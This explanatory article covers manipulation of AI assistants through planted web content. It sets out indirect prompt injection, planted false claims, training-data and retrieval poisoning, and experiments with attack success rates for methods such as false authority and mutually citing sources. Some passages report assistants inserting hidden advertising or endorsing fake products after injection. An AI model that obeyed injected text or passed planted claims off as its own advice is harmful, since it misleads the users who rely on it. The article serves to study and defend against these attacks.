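# Manipulation of AI assistant answers through injected content at scale

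## What does it mean to inject content into an AI assistant?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini answer questions with a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. To answer questions about the present world, an assistant also searches the web, opens pages, and consults files or notes from earlier conversations. Strangers can write or alter much of this material. Content injection means publishing or inserting text so that an assistant will read it and change its answers. This text is called planted content.

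OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly active users as of 31 August 2026. Someone who asks it about a product or an election may get a stranger's words in the answer without ever visiting the page they came from.

### From question to answer

Suppose a user asks an assistant for the age of the lighthouse in Tarnwick, a fictional town. When the model starts to write its answer, that question is only a small part of the text it works from. All of that text, whatever its source, is called the context.

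The first part is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places in every conversation before the user types anything, for instance about tone, forbidden subjects and the use of search. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* explains that the application adds the user's input to the system prompt and feeds both to the model as a single command. Outsiders normally cannot change the system prompt, but anyone who did would affect every conversation at once.

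Many assistants also have a memory, a store of facts and preferences from earlier conversations. The software might add a note that the user travels with two children. These notes usually come from something the user said, but an assistant that can save notes can also save part of a page it has just read.

The user can also supply content, such as an attached file or the page open in the browser. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied an early case, a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser that passed the text of the current page to Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant. The text that reached the model did not always match what a person saw on the screen.

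Most outside text arrives through retrieval, which means fetching material, usually by web search, and adding it to the context. Microsoft had not published full details of Bing Chat, but Greshake and colleagues named its main components. One turned the conversation into a search query, a second ran the search, a third generated the answer and a fourth attached the citations. For the lighthouse, such a search might return a page from a heritage register, plus a travel blog and a forum thread, both of which anyone could have written.

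Assistants that act for their users take in even more content. OpenAI writes that browser agents (assistants that operate a web browser) may encounter untrusted instructions in emails and attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, forums, social media posts and arbitrary web pages.

The model generates its answer from all this one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and everything in the context can affect the choice of each token. An assistant may search again after reading the first results, so one page can influence which pages come next. Greshake and colleagues saw Bing Chat read a planted instruction and then run further searches for material to support it. The finished answer and the pages behind it then become part of the context for the user's next question. In most of the researchers' demonstrations, the effect of the planted text lasted for the rest of the session.

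### One stream of text

The software that assembles the context has a record of where each piece came from, but the model receives that record only as more text, if at all. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes how every token in the context passes through the same attention mechanism, which relates each part of a text to the others, and nothing built into that mechanism separates instructions from data. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE* that when a conventional model first converts tokens into lists of numbers, a given token gets the same numbers whether it appears in the operator's instructions or in an uploaded document. The model has to infer from the surrounding text which of the two it is reading.

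Developers put markers around the system prompt, the user's messages and the retrieved pages, and they train the model to obey the first two and treat the third only as information. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such markers as useful engineering that creates no hard security boundary. Zverev and colleagues test how well the markers work by placing an unrelated instruction in the part of the input reserved for instructions, then placing the same one in the part reserved for data, and comparing the outputs. A model that separates the two properly carries out the instruction only in the first case. In their earlier work with this test, no model they tried did so reliably.

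One explanation comes from studying models' internal activity. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained classifiers to detect from this activity which source label a passage carried. They used identical passages under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. When they tested text whose style suggested a different source from its label, the internal activity mostly matched the source suggested by the style.

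Developers have largely fixed a similar weakness in older software called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. The remedy is to send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no counterpart to this remedy because there is "only ever 'next token'", and he thinks the flaw may never be fully closed. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, similarly describes prompt injection as a problem that can't be solved once and then left alone.

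Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn the intuition into a theorem. Imagine an ideal observer who sees one internal representation from the model and has to guess whether it belongs to trusted or untrusted text, with even odds at the start. The lowest error rate the observer can reach is

$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

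TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations. It is 0 when their distributions are identical, so the observer can only guess, and 1 when they never overlap, which is the only case with zero error. Single words clearly overlap, since "the" occurs in both instructions and documents. In the deeper layers, where the model has combined each word with its context, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap rather than prove it. Even if the error is above zero, it could be tiny. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of zero error for models of this type, but gives little indication of how often a well-trained model will fail. It does not cover systems that keep trusted and untrusted text apart by design, for example by leaving decisions about permissions to separate software.

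### Instructions and claims

Suppose the owner of a café beside the lighthouse at Tarnwick runs a travel blog. The owner adds a sentence among the ordinary paragraphs of a page, telling any AI system that reads it to recommend the café. When a user asks how old the lighthouse is, the assistant correctly answers that it dates from 1868, then praises the café's scones without being asked.

An indirect prompt injection is planted content that contains instructions addressed to the model. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes it from a direct injection, where the instruction is in input that goes straight to the model, such as a user's message. In an indirect injection, the instruction is in external content that joins the context later. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* emphasizes that a third party is responsible, rather than the user or the AI.

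Now suppose the blog only states that the lighthouse dates from 1702 and is the oldest on the coast, which the owner knows is false but expects to be good for business. The assistant finds the page and tells the user that the lighthouse dates from 1702, with a link. This is a planted claim, a false or slanted statement offered as evidence, with no instruction to the assistant. The assistant did what its designers intended by finding a source and reporting its contents.

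An assistant endorses a planted claim when it presents the claim as its own advice or finding. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), a study of manipulated web content, applies this definition strictly. When scoring health questions, it counts any answer that recommends the planted treatment as an endorsement, even one that also advises the user to see a doctor.

The café owner's instruction is suspicious whether or not anything in it is true, because a travel page has little reason to address a machine. But a filter that looks for such instructions can flag harmless text and miss real attacks. When Google searched a large archive of web pages for injections in 2026, many of the hits were harmless text from research papers, educational blog posts and security articles about injection. Attackers have also learned to sound less like programmers. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to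 resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, which means winning someone's trust under a pretext. The company adds that, for a filter that screens incoming text, spotting such an attack becomes as hard as spotting a lie.

A planted claim presents the filter with that harder problem from the start. The dates "1702" and "1868" have the same form, so telling which is right requires independent knowledge of the lighthouse, and the assistant may have searched because it had none. Other pages help if they exist and did not copy from the blog. The filter can't rely on intent either, because a blogger who misread a plaque would have published the same sentence in good faith.

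Falsehoods in general circulation rarely contain commands. *Beyond Belief* (2026), a study of how language models handle misinformation, estimates that 2.1% of the claims rated false in a fact-checking archive contain a request for the reader to do something (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.7%). Those claims were mostly aimed at people, so the figure describes ordinary misinformation better than content written for an assistant. Still, it suggests that a search for commands would catch few false claims.

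*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI models that help examine digital evidence, finds that current defences assume an injection arrives as an instruction. One detector it discusses gives a model a test instruction and raises an alarm if the incoming text overrides it. A false date would not trigger the alarm because it doesn't override the instruction. However, a false claim that evades detection may not change the model's answer. The same paper cites a test by Thornton (2026) in which planted comments claiming that code had already passed an audit made no significant difference to the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models.

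Perfectly separating instructions from data would not solve this either. An assistant that did so would ignore the order to praise the café but could still report 1702. The security condition that Pant and colleagues define allows a model's decisions to depend on the meaning of outside text. They note that a stricter condition, allowing untrusted text no influence, would rule out ordinary question answering.

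### Planting text in the training data

The café owner's instruction and the false date both affect the assistant while it is writing its answer. Training-data poisoning happens earlier, when developers train the model on huge collections of text, much of it from the web. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit that text. If the false date appeared on enough pages when a developer collected the text, a later model might give 1702 from its training, without a search or a link.

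The two routes, retrieval and training data, differ in how long the damage lasts and who can repair it. A page can mislead an assistant through retrieval as soon as a search engine lists it. It stops misleading new conversations once its owner corrects it or the search engine drops it, and any stored copies have expired. The exception is a note saved in the assistant's memory, which can outlast the page it came from. A conversation that already contains the false date keeps it until the user starts a new one. Poisoned training data has no effect until a new model comes out, perhaps many months later, but the effect can then last as long as anyone runs that model. Taking down the page by then doesn't fix the model. The developer has to discover the error without a citation pointing to its source, then train the model further or replace it.

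Training is also the less certain route for someone planting content. An outsider can check within days whether an assistant quotes a page, but cannot easily learn whether a developer collected the page, filtered it out, or trained on it to no effect. In a related comparison, Greshake and colleagues wrote that indirect injection takes less technical skill and money than a backdoor attack, which builds a hidden behaviour into the model itself, and requires almost no control over the model.

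A single page can mislead today's assistants through search and future ones through training. This makes it harder to trace the source when a chatbot repeats a falsehood. If the falsehood disappears when the user switches search off, it probably came from retrieval. If it remains, it may have come from the training data, a saved note or a guess.

### The warning of 2023

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and at first people mostly pictured a user typing malicious instructions into a chatbot. Greshake and colleagues studied attacks from outside the conversation. They built mock assistants on two OpenAI models of the time, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4, and gave them prepared search results, e-mails and a simple memory. They also tested Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4. To avoid exposing real users to the injected text, they opened pages stored on their own computers in Edge, whose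 sidebar passed the text to Bing Chat.

Several of their demonstrations changed the answers themselves. Planted instructions made Bing Chat summarise search results wrongly, deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, and insert advertising without disclosing it. Instructions that described a conservative or liberal person, without naming any political topic, slanted its answers on multiple topics. In another test, when instructed to avoid *The New York Times*, Bing Chat claimed that the newspaper had lost its credibility and cited an irrelevant article about Twitter removing the paper's verification badge.

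These demonstrations used models that newer ones have long since replaced, and Greshake and colleagues gave no success rates, leaving measurement to later work. Their account of why such answers might do harm has lasted better. An assistant writes fluently and cites sources, so users may rely on it more than they should, especially where checking is difficult, as with long documents or sources in a foreign language. They also thought states might use planted instructions to control the narrative on chosen topics.

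Greshake and colleagues also warned, though they had not tested this, that malicious actors could flood the internet with disinformation to dominate chatbots' summaries. This would require many planted claims but no instructions to the model. Some researchers at the time believed AI would change little about disinformation, because spreading it had always been harder than writing it. Greshake and colleagues replied that a manipulated search assistant, with its large user base, might also help spread it.

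## How can one page or comment change the answers of many users?

A page can influence an answer only if the assistant's search returns it. Suppose three people planning a trip to Tarnwick ask an assistant where to have lunch near the lighthouse, whether any café in town suits small children, and how to spend a wet Sunday there. Because Tarnwick is small, the assistant's web searches for all three questions may well return the same forum thread about eating out. If a café's owner has posted in that thread, the comment is in the context for all three answers, even though the owner never saw the questions and has no access to the assistant.

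People who open the thread can read the other comments, including any that call the scones dry, but the assistant's users may see only a summary. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, studied 30,000 answers from Reddit Answers, a feature of the discussion site Reddit that summarises its users' posts. The feature routinely merged comments from several communities into one answer. First-person phrasing was much rarer in the answers than in the original comments, which made it harder to tell that a statement was one person's experience.

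A single post can change an answer without anyone intending it. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries shown with its search results, reach more than 2 billion people, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). In December 2025, Grossman, Smith and colleagues tried a trending search about who had won a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua (*How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, 2026). The match was not until later that night, but the overview declared Paul the winner. It cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, made that claim.

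### Earlier tests on closed collections

The best-known early experiments used a fixed collection of documents instead of the live web. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose a set of target questions and a false answer for each, then added five texts per question to a collection of millions. They reported an attack success rate of 90%, rising to 97% in one test with about 2.7 million genuine texts in the collection. The models included GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, both long out of date.

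Zou and colleagues also give two conditions for a planted text to work. The system must retrieve the text for the target question, and the model must then give the attacker's intended answer because of it. Both conditions apply to the open web as well.

Their threat model assumed that the attacker could write into the collection. For collections built from Wikipedia, they justified this assumption with an estimate that someone could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. The assumption is much stronger for a company's private archive. The attacker also picked the questions in advance, but nobody can predict the wording of every question about lunch in Tarnwick.

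Anyone can publish a page on the open web, but it is hard to get a search to return it. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) note in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that this difficulty sustains a conventional search-optimisation industry worth more than $80 billion a year. They asked whether assistants already rely on particular pages that the public can write to, rather than assuming special access.

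### Different questions, the same pages

Assistants seldom search for the user's exact words. For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) sent 651 questions about home internet in the United States to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity every day from June to September 2026. They used small models such as GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The systems wrote new searches for every answer. When Chen and Koudas replayed the questions to see the searches, ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had returned.

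Although the searches vary, the citations cluster on certain websites. *Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026) measured this for Swiss consumer questions with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every website receives the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a single website receives nearly all of them. The average across four AI search products was 0.715. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) used 712 questions on politics, health and the environment, and found that the assistants cited a fairly narrow group of websites repeatedly and a very large number of others only rarely. In Chen and Koudas's data, Reddit alone received 13% of Gemini's citations.

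However, Reddit contains an enormous number of threads, so heavy use of the site doesn't show that any one thread matters. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech counted individual pages instead. They studied deep-research agents, assistants that break a question into many searches and write a long report with citations. Their 176 questions formed 11 clusters, each on one topic, such as cancelling an internet contract, brunch in Detroit, antivirus software or dating apps for divorced men over 50. A language model produced most of the questions by rephrasing others, changing the wording, formality, urgency or place.

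The study ran the questions through three open-source systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All three used Google results and had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, write the reports. User-generated content made up 16.7% of the pages that Co-STORM retrieved, 18.7% of STORM's and 23.4% of OmniThink's. More than half of the user-generated pages were on Reddit.

To find pages that kept coming back, Zhang and colleagues defined the recurrence of a page $u$ over a set of related questions $Q$:

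$$\text{recurrence of } u = \frac{\text{number of questions } q \text{ in } Q \text{ with } u \text{ in } R_A(q)}{\text{number of questions in } Q}$$

Here $R_A(q)$ is the set of pages that agent $A$ retrieves for question $q$. A page's recurrence is the share of the questions for which the agent retrieves it. A thread that an agent retrieves for 6 of 12 questions has a recurrence of 0.5. One YouTube video reached the maximum of 1, because OmniThink retrieved it for all 11 questions in a cluster comparing two household cleaning appliances.

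In at least 10 of the 11 clusters, each system retrieved at least one user-generated page for two or more questions. STORM had 163 such recurring pages, Co-STORM 54 and OmniThink 40. The number varied widely by topic. STORM had 48 for questions about leaving the internet provider Comcast, but only one for questions about weight-loss supplements. Of the 181 pages that recurred in STORM or Co-STORM, 37 recurred in both.

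The study's design favoured high counts. Zhang and colleagues chose topics on which people consult forums and manipulation could be profitable, and rephrasings of one question resemble each other more than questions from different people do. Two appearances is also a low threshold in a cluster of 33 questions, the size of the Comcast cluster. The study shows that shared, editable pages exist for many such topics, but it doesn't measure how common they are across everything people ask.

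In *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026) tested whether personalisation sends different users to different sources. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash about political parties in the United States and Japan, and gave the models profiles of users with different political knowledge and views. The mix of publishers that each model cited stayed nearly identical across profiles. This result concerns types of publisher rather than individual pages, but it gives little reason to think that a user's profile would keep a widely retrieved page out of the answer.

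### Changing a page without touching the web

Finding a recurring page doesn't prove that a comment on it would change an agent's answers, so Zhang and colleagues tested this with software that sat between the agent and its search results. When a search returned a chosen page, the software added a short passage promoting a fictitious product, service or business to the agent's copy. The real page was unchanged, so no one else saw the passage. If the search didn't return the page, the agent received the ordinary results.

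In the main test, the researchers changed one page per topic for each system, adding about 13 words to the snippet, the short extract that accompanies a search result. They then recorded whether the search returned the altered page to the agent (exposure), whether the report cited that page (citation), and whether the report named the fictitious item (mention).

| System | Exposure | Citation | Mention | Mention, given exposure |
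|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The first three columns are shares of all runs. The last counts only the runs in which the agent received the altered text, and the study's most quoted figure, 38 to 51%, comes from it. The abstract presents that range as the share of reports that cited the planted content. The introduction correctly describes it as the share that named the item when the search returned the altered snippet. Over all runs, 34 to 61% of reports cited the page and 22 to 37% named the item.

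A second range in the abstract, 30 to 53%, needs the same correction. The abstract describes it as a citation rate from altering an entire Reddit community, but in the results it is again the rate at which reports mentioned the item when the agent had been exposed to the planted passage. In this test, Zhang and colleagues altered three pages per topic and supplied full threads instead of snippets. The passage, now about 130 words, made up 0.5 to 3.9% of all the text that the agents retrieved. Across all runs, 18 to 31% of the reports named the item. Surrounding the passage with a long genuine discussion weakened its effect but did not remove it.

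The three systems differed partly because of how they choose what to keep. Co-STORM adds each returned snippet to its working notes, so it cited the altered page every time it received the page. OmniThink keeps only the passages closest in meaning to the section it is writing, which excluded some of the planted text. Results also varied by topic. Among exposed runs, STORM named the fictitious roadside-assistance company every time and the fictitious cryptocurrency never, though each cluster contained few exposed runs. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model is more cautious about an unknown currency, but they did not test that explanation.

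An agent can also cite a page without repeating the name planted in it, as STORM did in roughly a third of the reports that cited such a page. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) examined ordinary use of commercial assistants, collecting 60,000 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026 by asking each of 200 questions many times. Even when two ChatGPT answers came from the same search query and cited the same websites, their lists of recommendations or facts differed somewhat. Citation counts are therefore a poor measure of what answers recommend.

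After a draft of the Cornell Tech study became public, moderators of a medical supplement forum reported that promoters were already targeting them, and Zhang and colleagues added a test on supplements. They collected posts from supplement forums by people deciding whether to take something, kept those about substances with little or no authoritative evidence behind them, and turned them into 460 questions. They gave these questions to Co-STORM and tried to get a non-existent compound into its reports.

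The agent received the planted text for 99 of the 460 questions (21.5%). It cited the text in its working notes for 97 of them, and 46 final reports named the compound (10% of all questions). The exposure rate was about a third of Co-STORM's in the main test, probably because these questions were far more varied. When the agent did receive the text, it got into the report almost as often as in the main test (46.5% compared with 50.6%), so the main obstacle for this system was getting the page to the agent.

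Zhang and colleagues describe the result as the agent recommending a fake compound 10% of the time, but they measured whether the compound's name appeared. In the example they print, the report includes a statement that some dissatisfied users had switched to the compound, which is weaker than advising anyone to take it. The questions also came from Reddit posts, so searches for them may be more likely than usual to return Reddit threads.

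### From a percentage to a number of answers

The expected reach of a planted text follows from two of these rates:

$$\Pr[\text{mention}] = \Pr[\text{exposure}] \times \Pr[\text{mention} \mid \text{exposure}]$$

For Co-STORM in the main test, this gives 0.606 × 0.506, or about 0.307, which matches the 30.7% in the table.

Suppose people ask an assistant 100,000 questions on one topic over ten months. Its searches return a particular thread for 20% of them, so a comment in that thread enters the context of 20,000 answers. If the model names the promoted product in half of those, 10,000 answers contain it. Rewording the comment could at most double that figure, because the other 80,000 answers never involve the thread. If the searches returned the thread for only 1% of the questions, and the model still named the product half the time, the total would drop to 500.

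The comment also has to stay online. If questions came in at a steady rate and a moderator removed the comment after one month, about 1,000 answers would name the product instead of 10,000. The real figure could be higher or lower, since search engines take time to index a new comment and to drop a removed one. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how long planted comments survive. Triedman told 404 Media (*It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*) that language models "export their trust to external content moderation strategies", meaning the work of volunteers on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. Reddit replied that it has been detecting and removing manipulated content for 20 years.

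The formula is this simple because the promoted items were fictitious. In the tests, they appeared in reports only when the agent had received the altered text. A real product can appear in answers without that text, since it may have been in the model's training data. Chen and Koudas found that 46% of the brand mentions in ChatGPT's answers had no supporting page. Someone measuring the effect of a comment about a real company would have to subtract the mentions that would have occurred without the comment.

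The figure of 10,000 would not be a dependable forecast either, because all of those answers rely on one thread. If the search engine stopped returning that thread, the product would disappear from all the answers at once.

### How steady is the supply of readers?

The same question doesn't always bring back the same pages. Grossman and colleagues ran identical searches twice at the same moment and measured the overlap between the two lists of sources, dividing the number of sources in both lists by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 0.78 for ordinary Google results, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Small edits to the question, such as writing "what's" for "what is", changed the sources behind AI Overviews further.

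Schulte and colleagues found even less overlap, between 0.34 and 0.42 from one day to the next in early 2026. Repeating a question within 24 hours gave nearly the same range, so most of the variation came from chance in the systems rather than from changes to the web. Goyal and colleagues traced most of the variation between runs of Reddit Answers to retrieval. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that the answers vary too, with two answers to the same question putting different items first 32% of the time.

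This variation makes it hard to predict whether a planted comment will affect a particular person's answer, but it matters less for the total number of answers affected. If a thread turns up in 40% of runs, most people asking on a given day will get answers that don't include it, but over thousands of questions it will enter about 40% of the answers.

Changes in citations over several weeks do reduce the total number of answers that one page can influence. Chen and Koudas measured how much of the difference in citations between pages of the same website persisted from one two-week period to another. After two weeks, 40% persisted for ChatGPT, 47% for Gemini and 22% for Perplexity. After ten weeks, the figures were 14%, 29% and zero. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) compared links about two months apart and found an overlap of 18% for AI Overviews, against 45%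 for ordinary Google results. A popular page may therefore lose much of its influence within weeks. But old pages can also resurface. Zhang and colleagues recall that AI Overviews once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce after picking up an 11-year-old joke on Reddit.

A page or comment that changes one product's answers may not change another's. In the comparison by Grossman and colleagues, AI Overviews and Gemini had an average source overlap of only 0.11, although Google runs both.

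### Which commercial assistants are exposed?

Zhang and colleagues could not run their full test on OpenAI Deep Research or Gemini Deep Research because both retrieve pages on their companies' own servers, where outside researchers can't alter the copies. The full test would have required publishing planted text on the live web, which they considered unethical. They therefore only asked both products the same 176 questions and examined the citations.

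User-generated pages received 623 of Gemini's 5,157 citations (12.1%), but three of the 748 from OpenAI's product (0.4%). Of the user-generated pages Gemini cited, 102 appeared in reports on at least two questions in the same cluster. In May 2026, Mochizuki and Noguchi found a similar contrast for sources where users or site owners can publish freely, a category that includes personal websites as well as platforms. These sources made up at most 0.1% of GPT-5's citations, but 12.9% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's for the American questions and 17.2% for the Japanese ones.

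The citations can't establish that OpenAI's products are nearly immune to this kind of manipulation, because an assistant may read a page, use something from it and cite another source or none. Gemini's citations also don't show how often it would repeat a planted comment. The mention rates were measured on three open-source systems running on GPT-4o-mini, and a current model might be less easily influenced by the same thread. 404 Media's headline about how easily Reddit can manipulate AI search goes beyond what those tests show.

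### Being mentioned and being believed

The 10,000 answers in the example would persuade fewer than 10,000 people. Some users ask more than once, and others stop reading before they reach the product. The lists that Busch-Geertsema and colleagues collected averaged between eight and nine items, so a planted name might be the last of nine. Readers may also doubt a company they have never heard of, or follow the link and see that the recommendation rests on one comment.

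If one answer in a hundred led to a purchase (another invented figure), the comment would bring in 100 sales. Zhang and colleagues studied the reports without human readers, so they couldn't measure the real rate. It probably depends a lot on how the assistant presents the name, since "one forum user recommends it" gives a reader more reason for caution than "the best choice is".

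## When does an assistant repeat a planted claim as its own advice?

Suppose the café owner also falsely claims on the blog that the café has won a regional award. A visitor asks an assistant where to have lunch in Tarnwick, and the search returns the blog. The assistant might ignore the page, or cite it only for the café's opening hours. It might write that the café's own blog mentions an award, which lets the visitor decide how much weight to give the claim. Or it might write that the award-winning café by the lighthouse is the best place for lunch. Only this last answer is an endorsement, and the assistant would have given it even though the blog contained no instructions.

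The mention rates that Zhang and colleagues measured include both of the last two answers, but repetition and endorsement can move in opposite directions. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026), an experiment on recirculating AI-generated text, found that complete false claims became more common in the output while explicit endorsement of them became rarer. Measuring endorsement therefore requires judging each answer, and the result depends on what the judge counts as endorsement.

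### The SearchGEO test

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* describes SearchGEO, a test run in mid-2026 on 13 models from eight families. The researchers wrote 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology, covering subjects such as diabetes supplements, password managers and tenants' rights. Most of the planted pages promoted an invented product or service. The researchers also prepared a reference answer to each question and checked it against authoritative sources.

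The models used search software that returned stored Google results, usually ten at a time. In the manipulated runs, the software replaced one or three of those results with planted pages, which were never published on the real web. If a model then searched for something unrelated, it received ordinary live results. Each model answered every question once with clean results and once under each of six manipulations, which gave 264 manipulated cases per model and 3,432 in all.

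GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether each answer recommended the planted product, counting hedged recommendations but not neutral mentions. It had also drafted the planted pages and was one of the 13 models tested, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7, a model from another developer, judge a sample of the answers again. Claude agreed with every verdict in the sample. After the researchers corrected one mistaken verdict, there were no endorsements of a planted claim in the 572 runs with clean results. The endorsements in the other runs therefore came from the planted pages.

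The software made sure that the first search returned the planted content, so SearchGEO doesn't estimate how often a real search would return it.

### Six manipulations

| Manipulation | Average success | Highest rate for one model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions: text that visitors don't see tells the assistant to promote the product | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden claims: text that visitors don't see presents false evidence for the product | 2.4% | 18.2% |
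| Misleading snippets: the extract in the search results praises the product, but the page doesn't mention it | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| False authority: one page appears to come from an institution or expert | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Apparent agreement: three pages of different kinds recommend the product separately | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Sources citing one another: an apparent authority, a review that cites it and a forum post that cites both | 37.2% | 75.0% |

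Hidden instructions succeeded in only two of 572 cases. Claims hidden in the same invisible parts of the page succeeded more often, most clearly on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, where the rate rose from 2.3% to 18.2%. Training models to resist commands in web pages seems to have worked well here, but it protects less against a sentence that only contains evidence.

The low figure for misleading snippets needs more caution because the models in SearchGEO usually received the page's text along with the snippet, so they could see that the page didn't support it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that models with search often answer from snippets alone, in which case they can't notice the mismatch.

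A single page with false authority succeeded about one time in seven. Other experiments help explain why. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) kept a question and a false answer fixed and varied only the answer's claimed source. Models adopted the answer far more often when the prompt attributed it to a credible outside source than when the user stated it as a personal belief. Text presented as the official output of a lookup tool was particularly influential. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives to evidence even when nothing in the conversation confirms that the source is real. Anyone can fake this kind of credibility by typing an institute's name at the top of a page.

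### Differences between models

Across all six manipulations, models endorsed the planted claim in 13.4% of cases on average, ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini, 9.1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 21.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The most effective manipulation also varied by model. Gemini 3 Flash was most vulnerable to apparent agreement, endorsing 72.7% of those claims. DeepSeek V4 Flash endorsed 34.1% of them, but 61.4% of claims supported by sources that cited one another.

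The two most resistant models seem to have resisted in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged that the planted pages might be coordinated, then answered from the remaining results. GPT-5.4-mini averaged only 1.4 searches per question, and the researchers think it relied mainly on what it had learned in training. That would help with password managers, which its training covered, but not with a subject too new for its training data. In a side test on software add-ons for AI agents, GPT-5.4-mini endorsed an invented add-on in 17 of 18 cases.

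### When several sources agree

The two most successful manipulations each used three pages, while the others used one. The researchers then tested on Gemini 3 Flash whether the number of pages or their variety mattered. The success rate was 39% with one source, 55% with two different sources that appeared to agree, and 77% with three. It also rose with the number of sources when they cited one another, but stayed roughly flat when the researchers returned two or three copies of one institutional page.

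This experiment covers only one model and 44 questions. The repeated page also belonged to a different type of manipulation from the varied ones, so the two conditions differed in more than variety. The result still makes sense, because giving weight to agreement usually works.

The rule works only if the sources are independent. Suppose the lighthouse dates from either 1702 or 1868, and both dates seem equally likely at first. Suppose also that a page about local history gives the right date 80% of the time and the other date 20% of the time. After one page that says 1702, the probability of 1702 is 80%. If three authors each investigated the question separately and all arrived at 1702, the probability is

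$$\Pr[1702 \mid \text{three pages}] = \frac{0.8^3}{0.8^3 + 0.2^3} = \frac{0.512}{0.520} \approx 0.985$$

1702 is wrong only if all three authors made the same mistake, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%. But if the second and third authors copied the first, one mistake is enough to produce all three pages, and the probability that 1702 is right stays at 80%. If the café owner wrote all three pages and would have put 1702 whatever the truth was, they are not evidence, and the probability goes back to 50%. Someone who reads only the three pages may be unable to tell these cases apart.

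Many real sources fall somewhere in between, such as two travel writers who visit separately but read the same plaque. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, quote a standard result for numerical estimates whose errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread. If the correlation between any two errors is $\rho$, then $k$ estimates are worth

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

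independent ones. When $\rho$ is 0, three estimates count as three. When it is 1, they count as one. At $\rho = 0.5$, three are worth 1.5, and even a hundred are worth slightly less than two. A large number of connected pages therefore adds very little evidence, but a reader who simply counts pages will think the case is overwhelming.

### Do models notice copies?

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested this with false claims about invented people, which the models could not check against what they knew. The models saw either one news report of a claim or three identical reprints from different invented outlets. The reprints raised acceptance from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, and from 21% to 90% for Microsoft's phi4. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of the claims after a single report. The models accepted true claims about invented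 people about as often as false ones, so they were responding to the reports alone.

SearchGEO found that copies made no difference, but it repeated one institution's page, while these reprints appeared under three different names. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims, which fits SearchGEO's finding that variety matters more than repetition. But phi4 still accepted 62% in that case, well above its rate for a single report.

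Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, accepted 76% of the claims after three identical reprints and 100% after three reports in different words. It did better only when a note explained that the identical reports were reprints of one wire story, and then it accepted none. The note had little effect on Llama 3.2 and phi4. Web searches seldom supply such a note, and copies are common in ordinary news. Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% of a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy from another outlet, mostly because of news agencies, shared ownership and syndication. An assistant can thus mistake copies for confirmation even when nobody intends to deceive it.

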